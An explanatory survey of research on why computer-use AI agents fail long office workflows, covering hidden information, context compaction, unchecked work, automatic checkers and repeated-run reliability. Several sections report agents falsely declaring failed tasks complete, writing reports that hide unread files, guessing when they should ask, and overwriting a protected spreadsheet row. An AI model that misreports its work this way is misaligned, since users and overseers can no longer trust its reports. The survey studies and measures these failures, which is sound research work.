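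The work required for each item affected success more than the length of the task did. GPT-5.4 got 69.0% of the items right when a task used two applications, but 34.7% when it used three. The difference between shorter and longer tasks was seven points. The tasks with more applications also involve different kinds of work, so the number of applications may not fully explain the drop.

Agents also stopped too early. In one insurance task, GPT-5.4 added only two of the five supporting files to the claim form before moving on to the closing email. It didn't attach the required files, typed the subject in the address field and never sent the message.

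Wu and colleagues tried giving each item to a fresh agent. They used a weaker system, the Agent S2.5 framework with GPT-5, and its success rate on individual items fell from 25.3% to 16.0%. In one expense report, the first four agents did their work correctly, but the fifth removed uploaded receipts and failed to put them back. The sixth found all the amounts filled in, interpreted its task as uploading a receipt, and reported that it had finished.

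Showing the agent how to do the work was more effective. Wu and colleagues recorded a person processing a few items and gave the agent the relevant part of the recording at each step. With this demonstration, the undivided system got 41.2% of items right. When the work was also divided, the figure was only 27.4%, because an agent could still receive a damaged form without information about what had gone wrong.

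## Missed, hidden and changing information

A user's instruction seldom contains everything an agent needs for an hour of office work. The rest is in emails, old forms and chat messages, and some of it may change before the agent finishes. Hidden state is information that a task depends on but the instruction leaves out, which the agent must find and keep current. Yuan and colleagues conclude in *OSWorld 2.0* that agents fail long workflows largely because they lose track of information, and less because they can't click or write code.

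### One expense claim from start to finish

In Task 008, a researcher wants to claim the registration fee, flights and hotels after attending the NeurIPS 2025 conference and giving a talk at Stanford. According to the instruction, receipts are in the mailbox, charges are in the bank account, some files are on the desktop, and the user's personal details are in an earlier claim. Yuan and colleagues describe a run that took 493 steps across five applications and earned a partial score of 76%.

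The reimbursement guideline is already open when the agent starts. It lists an account code for each kind of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfare and 10148 for the subsistence allowance, and explains which documents to attach. The agent reaches the form almost 300 steps later, when it must either have an exact record of these rules or open the guideline again.

The mailbox contains messages from NeurIPS, Stanford, Cathay Pacific and Airbnb. One Airbnb receipt, for four nights in Menlo Park, lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for service and $247.38 for taxes, for a total of $2,353.99. Someone used to filing expenses would look for the total, but an agent that takes the first large figure would claim $508 too little. The receipt is in US dollars and the claim is in Hong Kong dollars, so the agent also has to remember the currency.

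The form requires an employee number and a cost center, which are not in any of the emails. The agent found both at step 139, in the earlier expense report that the user had mentioned. Without that hint, it would have had to infer that an old report would contain the same fields. An agent that copies from an old report also risks including details about the previous trip along with those about the person.

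At step 249, the agent filtered the bank transactions by "Travel" and found four charges, two for flights and two for Airbnb stays. An accountant would compare these with the receipts, which would expose a wrong total. But a bank charge confirms only the amount, not the account code or the location that sets the daily allowance.

The task can also change midway. In her September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan described a Gmail pop-up notifying the agent that one of the numbers has changed. A person would read the message and correct everything that depends on the old number. That could include the attachments, which the agent in this run built at step 274 with a script that pasted screenshots of the evidence into three documents. An agent that closes the pop-up as a distraction will submit a claim based on the old number.

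Finally, the evidence may be incomplete or contradictory, with no file that resolves it. The agent should then ask the user before submitting, but according to Yuan, agents tend to guess or ignore the problem.

In the steps that Yuan and colleagues annotated for this run, the agent did most of the difficult collecting but made small mistakes near the end. It entered five expense lines with the amounts it had checked and submitted the report, but it got details of the daily allowance's location wrong and left some images out of the attachments. The annotated steps include neither a mid-task email nor a question to the user.

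### Ten kinds of difficulty

Yuan and colleagues labeled every task with the challenges it contains, choosing from ten types. The table shows the scores on each type for the two leading models for which they published a breakdown, in runs limited to 500 steps. Each score cell gives the partial score, then the share of tasks fully completed.

| Challenge | Tasks | What the agent must do | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
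|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring what is not stated | 43 | Find facts the instruction omits, such as an employee number | 50.4% / 18.6% | 47.3% / 14.0% |
| Tracking many items | 43 | Keep many rows, records or events correct | 52.5% / 11.6% | 50.6% / 14.0% |
| Settling conflicting sources | 39 | Decide which of several contradictory sources to trust | 48.0% / 15.4% | 51.4% / 20.5% |
| Noticing changes | 10 | Revise the plan when a new message arrives | 45.1% / 30.0% | 46.2% / 30.0% |
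| Combining sources | 46 | Match facts from emails, documents and records | 52.9% / 13.0% | 52.4% / 13.0% |
| Asking the user | 6 | Notice that something is missing or wrong and ask | 52.0% / 16.7% | 43.1% / 16.7% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | Apply a written guide, a video or an earlier example | 43.2% / 9.1% | 37.5% / 9.1% |
| Visual and spatial precision | 45 | Place, align or time things exactly | 43.9% / 13.3% | 51.2% / 11.1% |
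| Editing media | 30 | Produce or change images, video, audio or 3D models | 44.0% / 13.3% | 47.0% / 6.7% |
| Moving screens | 6 | Act on a display that changes between look and click | 36.1% / 33.3% | 57.8% / 50.0% |
| All tasks | 108 | | 49.1% / 13.9% | 49.5% / 13.0% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest in the first four rows, all of which involve hidden state.

To infer what a task doesn't state, an agent often has to know where a fact should be, such as the employee number. Some tasks also don't say which program to use, whereas the original OSWorld always named it.

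When a task involves many items, an agent can handle a few records properly and then apply a rule to only some of the rest. Task 006 asks the agent to collect the CVs of a group of applicants. MiniMax M3 identified the applicants but delivered only one of the expected files. It missed CVs that had come by email and others that needed a password or a link.

Conflicts between sources can be hard to see. In her talk, Yuan described a task in which the agent must buy two adjacent concert seats. On the seating chart, two free seats look adjacent, but the seat numbers in the page's code show that they aren't. An agent that looks at only the chart or only the code won't know there is a conflict.

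Noticing changes requires the agent to keep checking places it has already read. The purchase-order case below shows how this goes wrong.

### Finding the cause of a failure

In the table, both models scored lower on following tutorials than on any of these four types. Each completed three of the ten tasks with mid-task changes, more than twice its overall rate, so completion rates alone would make noticing changes look like a strength.

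A category's score can't show what caused the failures in it. The 108 tasks have 290 challenge labels, about 2.7 each, so one failed task lowers the average in two or three categories even if only one challenge caused the failure. An agent may also fail before it reaches the challenge, or avoid it by taking another route.

Yuan and colleagues therefore examined runs by Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and MiniMax M3 and gave each pairing of a task with a challenge one of three labels:

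- Handled: the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it, including by a workaround that suits the task.
- Blocked: the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- Untested: the agent never reached the challenge, failed for another reason or took a shortcut past it.

The labels can differ from the score in either direction. GPT-5.5 passed Chrome's dinosaur game with a script that played for it, so its pass counts as untested. Opus 4.7 lost points on a visa application but was labeled "handled" for asking the user, because the remaining loss came from how the scoring program compared answers. GPT-5.5 was also labeled "handled" for combining sources in Task 001, where it took a schedule of project defenses from email attachments, added the required ones to a calendar and removed only the personal events that clashed.

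This method is better suited to finding causes than a category average is, and the conclusion about hidden state rests on it. The evidence is thinner for some types because only ten tasks involve noticing changes and only six involve asking the user, so one or two runs could change the results for those types. Differences between models are also uncertain. Yuan said in her talk that Claude models tend to do better with changing environments and with combining sources, but the partial scores of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are within about a point of each other on both types.

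### A purchase order that changes midway

In Task 035, the agent has to add approved purchases to a workbook. A manager has already posted budget rules and vendor restrictions in a TeamChat channel. While the agent is reading another request, a new message makes an exception for one item. Later, a correction raises the hardware budget cap and changes the approved vendor. Emily, a colleague, also sends a late approval for a Salesforce purchase.

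An agent can carry out every click correctly and still produce the wrong order. Yuan and colleagues describe runs by three models, all of which made mistakes. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row (see the section on seeing the screen). Opus 4.7 left that row alone but missed Emily's approval. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but it missed the same approval, changed the protected row and included rejected purchases in its log.

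If a message arrives in a channel the agent has already read and closed, later screenshots of the workbook may not show that it arrived. A person placing a real order would probably check the channel again before sending it.

An agent that checks for changed information must also revise any decisions it made using the old information. For example, if it rejected a laptop for exceeding the hardware cap and the manager then raises the cap, it has to reconsider the laptop as well as apply the new limit to requests it hasn't read yet. Yuan and colleagues found that once an early decision had become part of an agent's plan, the agent often didn't fully correct it in response to later evidence.

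### Guessing instead of asking

In Task 024, the agent applies for a DS-2019, a document that exchange visitors need for a United States visa. It fills in nine questionnaires and attaches proof of funds. The financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. The agent cannot resolve this by searching, because the user has to supply a new certificate.

Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user about it, checked that the replacement showed $18,000 and submitted the application. Weaker runs submitted incomplete applications without asking, which could lead to a real applicant being rejected weeks later.

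The instructions in older tests may have encouraged this habit. According to Yuan, testers in the original OSWorld told agents not to ask questions and to do their best with what they had. Tuning an agent on such tasks would have done little to teach it when to stop and ask.

Guessing can also go unnoticed because it sometimes works. *EgoUseBench* (2026), which gives agents first-person images and a browser, includes 28 tasks with ambiguous requests. Four models chose the right item in 78 of 112 scored runs, and the researchers read each successful run to see what the agent knew when it chose. At least two items still fitted the request in 20 of the 23 successes by the model Terra and 18 of Gemini's 21. Terra and Gemini each received a clarifying answer before choosing in only one successful run.

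A check of the final state scores these guesses the same as informed choices. Terra succeeded in 82% of its runs, more than it would by picking at random between two items. It may have used weak clues, or the intended item may often have been the more obvious one. In either case, it could still choose wrongly for a user with less typical wishes.

Phone agents have a similar problem. *iPrefBench* (2026) distinguishes between details an agent can infer from a user's history and details it can get only by asking. By default, the best agent recovered 44.3% of the details it had to ask for.

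### How details disappear over hundreds of steps

A model's context window is the limited amount of text and images it can process at once. In a run of several hundred steps, the screenshots, actions and reasoning can fill it. The harness may then drop old screenshots, or the model may replace the earlier history with a summary, a process developers call compaction.

A summary can be accurate and still omit details the agent needs later. After reading the Menlo Park receipt, an agent might write "checked both Airbnb receipts against the bank". Two hundred steps later, it has to enter the amount in a form. It can open the email again, but if it relies on a vague memory instead, it may enter the price without taxes.

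Repeated summaries make the loss worse. If each summary keeps a detail 90% of the time, the chance that the detail survives five summaries is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If a claim depends on ten such details, and each is kept or lost independently, all ten survive less than 1% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show why an agent could keep most of the facts and still rarely finish a claim without a mistake.

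Yuan and colleagues attribute forgetting to agents keeping the state of a task only in compressed reasoning. In her talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan said that agents commonly pass a difficult check and fail an easy one. She explained that they are good at recognizing which part of a task matters most, but by step 300 they may have lost a number they read near the beginning.

A larger context window would reduce the need for summaries, but agents would still miss some information. They also drop requirements that are in the instruction itself, such as a file format or a naming rule. In research cited by *Beyond the Leaderboard*, web agents lost track of their goals while the information was still available to them.

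### Notes that outlast the context window

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a different way to handle a full context window. In Codex, the model can keep notes that carry over from one window to the next and search earlier windows for messages and tool outputs that aren't in its notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. OpenAI's examples are from programming, such as finding an old test result.

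The same design should suit an expense claim. The agent could note each receipt's total, currency and account code when it reads them, then search for anything it forgot to write down. But a search helps only if the agent notices that something is missing. Notes can also go out of date, for example if an email changes an amount and the agent doesn't revise its note.

OpenAI also reports better recall within a single context window. On its MRCR test, where a model must find the right one of eight similar items in a long text, Astra scored 96.3% at the longest lengths, compared with 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test question makes clear what to look for, but an agent filling in a form has to work that out.

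*LongHorizon-Harness*, discussed in the previous section, gives some independent support for the general idea: Qwen 3.7 Plus finished more workflows in a harness that records the state of the task. That was a different model in a different system, so the result doesn't measure the effect of Astra's notes.

OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message from the user as a new goal and forgot the original request, and that Astra combines the two. This would help when the user sends a changed requirement directly, but in the purchase-order task the agent first has to discover that the manager has posted a correction.

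### Whether better questions help

OpenAI also says that Astra is better at judging which gaps in a request matter. It fills routine gaps from context and asks the user about those that could affect the result. In Codex, the model can keep working on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply. If none comes, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but holds off on consequential decisions until the user answers.

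Independent results are less encouraging. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, first with the original instructions and then with requests from simulated users of different ages, jobs and levels of expertise. These users could leave out requirements or add their own, and the agents could ask them questions. On average, the agents met 68.9% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44.1% with the users' requests.

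Astra asked questions more often than the other models. On tasks that involved finding information, it asked at least one question in 23.0% of the runs with simulated users, compared with 11.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and less than 5% for each of the rest. On tasks that involved an action, such as a booking, Astra asked in 53.5% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 49.3%.

Of the 609 questions from all nine models, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated and the rest concerned no requirement at all. For Astra, only 15% concerned an omission. The share is low partly because of good behavior: on action tasks, the agents often asked for confirmation when the user wanted to review the work first.

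Li and colleagues then required Astra to ask at least one question before acting. With the simulated users, the share of requirements it met went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, its success rate fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five of those 36 runs went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success.

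The simulated users' answers explain much of that fall. In one case in the main experiment, an agent asked which year a request referred to. The users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every run failed. When given the original instruction, the agent didn't ask a question, and that run succeeded. In all, 78% of the users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. A real user who knows what they want should give more useful answers, so the experiment probably understates the value of asking.

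It also suggests that missing information was not the main problem. Of the runs that scored lower with a simulated user than with the original instruction, only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user told it but still got at least one requirement wrong. The agents in these tests read web pages through text-based tools, so the shares may differ for agents that work from screenshots.

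## Unchecked work and false reports of completion

An agent can have all the information it needs and still enter some of it wrong. Suppose that in the conference expense claim it leaves service charges and taxes out of the Airbnb price. It clicks Submit, and the next screenshot shows "Report submitted", which confirms only that the website received the form. To check the claim, the agent would have to open the submitted report and compare each field with the receipts.

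In the run described earlier, the agent made this kind of mistake with the daily allowance. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents sometimes don't change their plan even after noticing a problem in their work.

### How much effort goes into checking

Yuan and colleagues divided the agents' runs into five-step windows and labeled each by what the agent was doing. Agents spent 9.8% of the windows on verification, almost as many as on carrying out actions (10.1%). They spent more on making sense of the screen (15.5%), working out how their tools behave (13.8%) and extracting information (12.8%). At that rate, a run of 318 steps would include about six windows of verification out of 64.

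Agents spent even less on correcting mistakes, with recovery and repair together taking less than 7% of every model's budget. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent close to 3% on each.

These figures come from one run per model on each task, and they don't establish that more checking would have raised the scores. They also don't include a comparison with people, who may need only one look to check a form. An agent with a small share for repair may make few mistakes or may not notice them. The second is more likely here, because the four models whose behavior the team analyzed left at least 86% of the workflows incomplete.

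Opus 4.7 made repeated retries or recovery attempts in 98 of its 108 runs, though these took up a small share of its total effort.

### What went wrong in 122 failures

In their July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues examined causes more directly. They classified each of the 122 genuine failures in their sample by the earliest mistake that made the run fail.

| Where the failure began | What the agent did | Runs | Share |
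|---|---|---|---|
| Verification and feedback | Repeated an action that had no effect (36), stopped too early (8), skipped or botched a check (4) | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning | Repeated a failing plan (20), broke the task's requirements (18), relied on a feature that doesn't exist (5) | 43 | 35.2% |
| Execution | Chose the wrong place or control (9), gave invalid commands (6), lost earlier information (2) | 17 | 13.9% |
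| Other or unclear | | 14 | 11.5% |

Verification and planning failures were each more than twice as common as execution errors, and only nine runs failed because the agent picked the wrong place or control. But most of the verification failures did not involve a final review. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Early stops and poor checks, the mistakes closest to the expense claim example, accounted for 12 of the 122 failures.

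The shares of failures attributed to verification and planning also depend on how researchers define the two categories. *OSReward* (2026), a study of automatic judges, counts early stopping and repetitive loops as planning errors. If Dong and colleagues had done the same, planning would account for up to 71% of the failures they studied and verification for as little as 3%. The two language models that labeled the runs agreed only moderately on causes (Cohen's kappa was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The low share of clicking errors is a firmer result because it doesn't depend on how loops and early stops are classified.

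Dong and colleagues suggest that a simple program might catch the most common failure by looking for repeated actions on an unchanged screen. They haven't tested this, and they warn that a slow-loading page could trigger a false alarm. The program also wouldn't catch a wrong amount in a form, because the screen changes normally as the agent types.

### Following the path in OSWorld-Pro

A test that scores only the final result can't show where a run went wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones. Annotators recorded which subgoal each step of an agent's run was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The work produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

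Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with its score of 83.4% on the repaired OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 77.7%, or six more tasks than Opus 5.

The gap of about eight points between Opus 5's scores on OSWorld and OSWorld-Pro doesn't show how many OSWorld passes hide mistakes, because the benchmarks use different scoring and tasks. OSWorld scores only the final state. On OSWorld-Pro, a language model reads the whole run and decides whether the agent completed each subgoal at some point. An agent can therefore fail for skipping a subgoal even if it gets the right result, or pass even if it later undoes a subgoal it completed. OSWorld-Pro tasks also involve an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 for OSWorld.

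According to the step-by-step labels, 92.9% of Opus 5's keyboard actions moved a subgoal forward, compared with 89.0% of its clicks and 73.9% of its drags and pointer movements. MiniMax M3 made progress with 78.2% of its keyboard actions but only 39.0% of its clicks, so its developers would gain most from improving how it uses the mouse.

Agents also differ in how soon they give up on impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each one it attempted, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8, and MiniMax M3 spent 80.7. Even Opus 5 once took 59 steps unrelated to its goal.

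Two agents with similar completion rates can leave very different amounts of work unfinished. GPT-5.6 Sol finished 74.8% of the tasks and 93.1% of the feasible subgoals, while Opus 5 finished 75.7% of the tasks but 85.6% of the feasible subgoals. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Sol would have missed about 27% of the subgoals in its failed tasks, and Opus 5 about 59%.

The figures for subgoals are more reliable than those for action types. The judging model, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched human labels on whether a subgoal was completed 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at judging whether a single step made progress, with an agreement score of 74.7 out of 100 against 94.1 for a second person. Wang and colleagues treat fewer steps per completed subgoal as more efficient, so an agent that stops to reread a form scores as less efficient even if the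 check was worthwhile.

### Claiming success after failing

Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, measured how often browser agents report failed tasks as complete. They ran each of 519 tasks twice on websites they hosted themselves, once normally and once with an added fault that a competent user could notice and work around. In one type of fault, the website shows a false success message without saving anything. They scored each run by checking the data on the server, so an agent's report did not affect its score.

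The faults lowered six agents' pass rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points. In 75% of the classified failures, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Including the runs that fitted no category, most of which ended without such a declaration, lowers that share to about two-thirds.

Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. Four of the six agents declared nearly every run finished, so their declarations were almost no help in telling successful runs from failed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, failed 55.5% of all its runs with faults and 54% of those it declared finished. Opus 4.7 declared only about 65% of its runs finished. It passed about 45% of these, compared with 31.6% of all its runs, so its declarations were slightly informative.

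Agents failed 70% of the runs with forged success messages. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item on a shopping site, received a forged message and finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. On faults that required checking the result, people's pass rate fell by 10 points, while the agents' fell by 25 to 39.

Agents that saw only screenshots more often got stuck before they could declare anything. They declared 38% to 51% of their runs finished, but 65% to 94% of those runs had failed.

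Yin and colleagues designed these websites to cause trouble, so the rates are probably higher than on ordinary ones. But agents also stop too early without such faults. On *OSWorld 2.0*, labelers marked between 75.0% and 83.3% of each model's runs as "premature stop / false done". The label also covers agents that stopped without checking enough, and the labelers knew how each run had scored. GPT-5.5 received the label on 90 of its 108 runs, almost as many as the 94 workflows it failed to complete.

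Agents that work without a screen have the same problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at AppWorld, a set of personal tasks done through code. Among agents designed to signal completion, false reports of success made up 75.8% of failures, with rates for individual models ranging from 13% to 89%. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing files left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

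An agent may give a false report after doing much of the work correctly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had sent the changes to the wrong place, so they never reached the request they were meant for. The test results were valid evidence about another part of the job, but they did not show that the changes had gone to the right place.

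An unreported failure is worse for the user than a reported one because the user doesn't know where to look. If an agent files ten expense claims and says three need attention, the user can fix those three. If it reports all ten as done and three are wrong, the user has to check all ten or let three bad claims through. Delay can also make a mistake harder to correct. *AgentHorizon* (2026) separates mistakes that need only a short edit from those that require the user to reverse an outside action or involve other people. Correcting a wrong amount takes a short edit before the agent submits the claim, but may require the finance office's help after payment.

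### How well automatic checkers work

One remedy is to have a separate program or model check the work. The checker can miss an error by passing a failed run, or raise a false alarm by rejecting a successful one. *VeriCUA* (2026) measured how often checkers made each mistake on phone tasks in AndroidWorld and desktop tasks in OSWorld. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the share of successful runs that each checker accepted.

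| Test | Checker | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Vision-language model as judge | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| AndroidWorld | Automatically generated checks | 16.9% | 15.2% |
| AndroidWorld | VeriCUA | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| OSWorld | Vision-language model as judge | 27.9% | 25.0% |
| OSWorld | Automatically generated checks | 25.9% | 21.9% |

VeriCUA inspects the application before it writes its checks, and it can leave a run undecided. On AndroidWorld it gave a verdict on 82% of the runs, and 95.1% of those verdicts were correct. A user would still have to review the other 18%. These figures come from the system's own developers.

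How far a user can trust approved work depends on the agent as well as the checker. If the agent succeeds with probability *s*, and the checker passes a share *m* of failures and a share *r* of successes, then the share of approved work that is wrong is

$$\frac{m(1-s)}{m(1-s)+rs}$$

On OSWorld, the vision-language judge approved 27.9% of failed attempts (*m* = 0.279) and 75% of successful ones (*r* = 0.75). At those rates, about 7% of approved work would be wrong for an agent that succeeds 83% of the time. About 59% would be wrong for an agent that succeeds 20.6% of the time, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the June tests on OSWorld 2.0. The calculation assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same on longer tasks, which may be optimistic.

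Checkers do better when they have narrow questions to answer. The language models that help score *OSWorld 2.0* work from lists of yes-or-no checks, and in a validation on 20 tasks, the model chosen for the benchmark agreed with people on 98.5% of the checks. But the benchmark's creators knew what a correct result looked like when they wrote those lists, and a user who gives an agent an expense claim to file seldom writes one.

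The agent's own account can mislead a checker as well. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that language-model judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of completion. Reading the saved form or the order status would avoid this error, but a correct final state doesn't rule out every problem. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes how its developers filter training runs for a computer-use model, including a separate check for agents that made up personal details they should have asked the user for.

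Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had labeled successful and judged eight to be failures. One task asked for an item pictured with a desktop screenshot, and the agent had chosen a mattress pictured with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong labels is about 14% to 44%, but errors on that scale would distort the measured accuracy of any checker tested against such labels.

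## Why an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time

Even a perfect checker can confirm only that one run succeeded. The same agent can fail the same task an hour later, with the same instruction and files. Most benchmark scores come from one run per task or an average of several, and neither shows how many tasks an agent would complete every time.

### Two scores for repeated runs

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at the same task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. With a single attempt, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises or stays level, while pass^k falls or stays level.

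To estimate them, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then average over all tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname{avg}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \operatorname{avg}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, so the formula for pass^k gives the share of groups of *k* runs that contain no failure.

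The table applies the formulas to three invented tasks, with five runs of each and *k* = 3.

| Task | Successes in five runs | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a folder | 5 | 100% | 100% |
| Copy a total into a form | 4 | 100% | 40% |
| Crop a picture | 1 | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 66.7% of runs | 86.7% | 46.7% |

There are ten ways to pick three runs out of five. For the form, four of the ten groups leave out the failed run, so pass^3 is 40%. For the picture, six of the ten include the one success, so pass@3 is 60%. All the averages describe the same 15 runs, so a developer could advertise the average pass@3 of 87%, even though the average pass^3 of 47% is more relevant to a user who needs the work done right every time.

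### What one success is worth

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues measured how consistently an agent completes the original OSWorld tasks in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (April 2026). They ran Simular's Agent S3, with GPT-5 as its model, ten times on each task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. It therefore failed at least once on more than half of the tasks it was able to solve, or about 42% of all tasks.

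The researchers also ran three models three times on each task. The fourth column of the table shows what pass^3 would be if a model had the same chance of success on every task and its runs were independent. The last column, pass^3 divided by the average, is the chance that a model that has just succeeded at a task will also succeed on the next two runs.

| Model | Average per run | All three runs | All three, if chances were equal | Next two succeed after one success |
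|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% | 87% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% | 79% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% | 70% |

Claude solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three attempts (its pass^3), and its average success rate was 70.2%. If every task had the same 70.2% chance of success, pass^3 would have been about 35%. If Claude had always solved some tasks and always failed the others, pass^3 would have been 70.2%. The real figure is much closer to 70.2%, so Claude's failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

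One success is therefore good evidence that an agent will complete the same task again, but far from a guarantee. After Kimi K2.5 completes a task once, it has about a 30% chance of failing at least one of the next two runs.

### Removing randomness from the model

A language model normally picks each word or command at random from a list of likely candidates, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely candidate. Even then, results can vary slightly depending on what other requests the server is processing at the same time.

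Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed both sources of randomness from three small open models. In a further test, they also had each model write a plan from the instruction and the first screenshot and follow it in every run. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in all three runs.

| Model | Normal sampling | Randomness removed | Randomness removed, same plan each time |
|---|---|---|---|
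| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

The change helped two models and hurt the third. A model without randomness repeats both its successes and its mistakes. If its most likely first move is wrong for a task, it will make that move every time, while normal sampling would sometimes avoid it.

Even with the model's randomness removed, Qwen solved 29.3% of tasks per run on average but only 16.6% in all three runs. The two figures would have matched if the computer had also behaved identically each time, so the remaining variation probably came from outside the model. For example, a harness may take a screenshot just before a menu finishes opening in one run and just after in another. The model then receives a different image, takes a different action and may never return to the same path.

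These models are much weaker than the commercial ones, so the experiment doesn't show how the same treatment would affect a leading agent. Users often can't try it themselves either. For example, OpenAI's interface required a temperature of 1 for GPT-5.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

The researchers next kept the models the same and changed the look of the desktop in two ways. The first altered version had a mouse pointer twice the normal size, different icons, the dock at the bottom of the screen and the clock set to Tokyo time. The second had new wallpaper, a smaller pointer, a third set of icons, the dock on the right and the clock set to London time. They compared three runs on the normal desktop with one run on each of the three desktops.

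Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 61.2% of the tasks in all three runs on the normal desktop, but only 55.7% on all three of the different desktops. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, a drop that was not statistically significant, and Kimi K2.5 barely changed. The researchers call the changes purely cosmetic. That is debatable for the time zone, which could affect a task that depends on today's date, but moving a dock shouldn't affect whether someone can edit a spreadsheet.

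Users' computers differ from a benchmark's virtual machine in their open windows, notifications, screen sizes and program versions, as well as their wallpaper and dock. Repeated runs on identical machines therefore probably overstate how consistently an agent will perform across an office's computers.

### Clearer instructions and feedback

Unclear instructions had a larger effect. If an instruction can be read two ways, an agent may follow one reading in one run and the other in the next, but the scoring script accepts only one.

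To test this, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions. For each task, GPT-5 received the original instruction, the first screenshot, and the scoring script with its settings. It added any requirement that the script checked but the instruction omitted. One original instruction was to add an entry for the AI researcher Yann LeCun from Google Scholar to an existing table. The new version specified the file's location, the address of his profile, the six columns to fill in, and which publication to list. The agents' success rate on that task rose from 0% to 100%.

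In a separate experiment, the agents could retry a failed task up to five times. In one version, they were told only that the attempt had failed. In the other, a language model played the user and explained what was wrong, using the scoring script and the agent's run.

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in all three runs. In the retry rows, each run includes any retries. The last two rows come from an experiment on plans, described below.

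| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only of failure | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with feedback | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| Clarified, with the plan revised | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

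With clearer instructions, GPT-5 and Claude succeeded more often and more consistently. After one success, GPT-5's chance of succeeding on the next two runs rose from 79% to 85%, and Claude's rose from 87% to 92%. Kimi K2.5 also succeeded more often on average but was no more consistent.

However, these gains depend on information that a real user might not supply. Some clarifications spelled out what the user plainly wanted, but others gave the scoring script's requirements. In one task, the user asked for the addresses of five self-service machines in Shenzhen, but a faulty scoring script accepted only documents with exactly three entries. The clarified instruction therefore asked for three, and success rose from none of three runs to all three. Gains like that come from working around bad scoring and don't measure consistency.

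The rewriting also introduced errors. People corrected 25 of the 361 new instructions, 20 of which had made the task impossible and 5 of which had made it trivial. One user had complained that a picture was too dim, but GPT-5 misread the name of a scoring function and rewrote the complaint as a request to darken the picture. Another rewrite included the address of the forum thread the agent was supposed to find.

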